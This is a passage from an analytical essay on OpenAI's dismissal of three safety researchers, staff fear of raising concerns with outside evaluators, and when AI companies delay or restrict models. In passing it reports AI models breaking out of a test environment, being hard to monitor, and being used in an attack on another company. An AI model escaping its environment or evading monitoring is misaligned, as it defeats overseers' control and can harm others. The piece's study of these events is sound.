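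The researchers deny passing confidential information to anyone outside. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He says he kept his superiors informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
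- Wang says the issue was her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source of a news story about models that are hard to monitor. They mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

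These accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules, and the researchers may have sincerely thought they were following the rules as they stood. The researchers say that policies for the investigation were still being written while they worked on it. A company also has a legitimate reason to control details of its infrastructure, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that such details were among the information at issue. But disappearing messages are not evidence that anyone leaked a secret, and OpenAI has not published what it believes the three disclosed.

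None of them says that OpenAI fired them for one specific warning that executives had rejected, so the case offers little evidence about whether access gets a warning accepted. It does show that access does not always protect the person who has it. Balesni lost his job even though he was in touch with directors and top executives and believed that senior people supported his work.

### Whether staff will still speak up

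The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang said the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. This fits what Milliken and colleagues heard from employees elsewhere, but so far the evidence for this fear at OpenAI comes mainly from three people with a grievance. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations, including open discussion of safety.

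Any chilling effect will probably depend on where employees take their concerns. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI quoted by Nolan, says that California law generally protects employees who report wrongdoing to the authorities or inside their company. It does not protect those who go to private groups or the press, and he thinks it probably shouldn't. A cautious employee will conclude that complaining internally is fairly safe but contacting METR is not.

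Staff reluctance to talk to outside evaluators would matter most for problems the company has already decided to accept. METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI to examine the attack, and they needed staff who could tell them where to look. If staff answer only the exact question put to them, evaluators may keep their formal access but learn much less. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The value of that promise depends partly on how free employees feel to talk to them.

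Fear is also hard for executives to detect. If staff raise fewer concerns but executives act on the same share of them, the executives can truthfully say they are as responsive as ever.

The internal reports that California's SB 53 requires large developers to collect could provide a rough check. A sharp drop in reports in the months after October 2026 would support the researchers. A rise would be harder to interpret, because staff who no longer dare to talk to outsiders might use the official channel more.

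### When companies held back

AI companies sometimes delay or restrict a model. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download and run, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, and the company released it less than four weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was skilled at hacking. The Next Web reported that in early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. By the end of September OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release one called GPT-6.1 Astra.

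No public account traces any of these decisions to an individual employee's warning. The companies mostly explained them by citing what a model could do or tests they still wanted to run. Someone must have reported the results and perhaps argued about them, but it isn't clear who, or how far below the top executives that person worked. It also isn't known who made the August decision.

It is therefore impossible to tell whether the warnings behind these decisions reached senior people more directly than the seven in the table. Several of the seven failed despite being direct. The two employees wrote straight to top executives, Aschenbrenner wrote to directors, and Sutskever was an executive himself. These cases count against the prediction that direct warnings usually succeed, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that direct warnings succeed more often than indirect ones.

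### Launch pressure, stop authority and outside attention

Launch pressure is a somewhat better predictor. The executives cited it to the two employees, and the GPT-4o testers were objecting to an update that was otherwise ready to release. But companies under the same pressure also held models back. OpenAI slowed its next model in August 2026 even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to continue. Launch pressure also played no obvious part in the decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

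None of the people whose warnings were refused could stop anything themselves, which fits the view that the authority to stop work matters. But nobody knows whether the people behind the cautious decisions had that authority. Under OpenAI's published rules, its leaders make the final decision in every case. The August decision, unlike the two employees' emails, involved a threshold set in advance, because OpenAI had already said publicly which level of hacking ability would count as critical. Once a test crossed that threshold, going ahead would have meant explaining why the company had ignored its own rule, whereas executives could turn down the emails without explaining themselves to anybody.

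The most useful comparison is between May and August 2026, because it involves one company and much the same danger. In late May OpenAI saw its models break out of a test environment and let the test continue. In early August it found that a model was dangerously good at hacking and slowed down. Its safety staff were probably further from Altman, the chief executive, in August than in May, because the July reorganisation had put them under the research department. This suggests that distance from the chief executive was not the main influence on OpenAI's response.

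The situation changed when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Lawmakers were asking questions, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a petition for a slower pace. By the time OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, newspapers were reporting on the ignored emails, and the California attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had just opened inquiries or were about to.

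Outside attention is the best single explanation for the change at OpenAI, but it can't be separated from what the company learned. Executives who have watched their models attack another business may take the next warning more seriously even if no journalist hears of it. The August finding also looked more alarming than a few escapes from a test. Outside attention doesn't explain Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, which came three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

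### Which warnings become public

All of these conclusions depend on cases that somebody had a reason to reveal. As with banks, rejected warnings become public mainly through accidents and leaks. Companies themselves announce the cases in which they showed restraint, and they have an incentive to credit a rigorous test rather than a worried employee whose colleagues they overruled. If a warning led an engineer to fix a model quietly, it would appear in neither group.

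Direct access to executives could look less effective than it is, because failed warnings may be more likely to become public if they were sent to executives. Suppose staff send 100 warnings straight to executives, who act on 60, and another 100 through their managers, of which 20 lead to action. The direct route leads to action three times as often. But a journalist can use an email that an executive answered as evidence, whereas a remark that a manager forgot leaves no record. If one in ten of the 40 failed direct warnings becomes public, and one in a hundred of the 80 failed indirect ones, outsiders will hear of about five direct failures for every indirect one, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that writing to executives is a waste of time.

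Counts of published refusals are also an unreliable way to compare companies. OpenAI may reject more warnings than Anthropic or Google, or it may have more former employees who talk to reporters. A company's count may also be higher because its staff are less afraid to complain.

The public cases are more useful for disproving strong claims than for measuring anything. One well-documented email can show that a warning may reach the top of an AI company intact and still not be acted on because of a launch date, but not how often that happens. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, but they would learn more about access from a year of the safety emails its executives received, with a record of what each executive did next.
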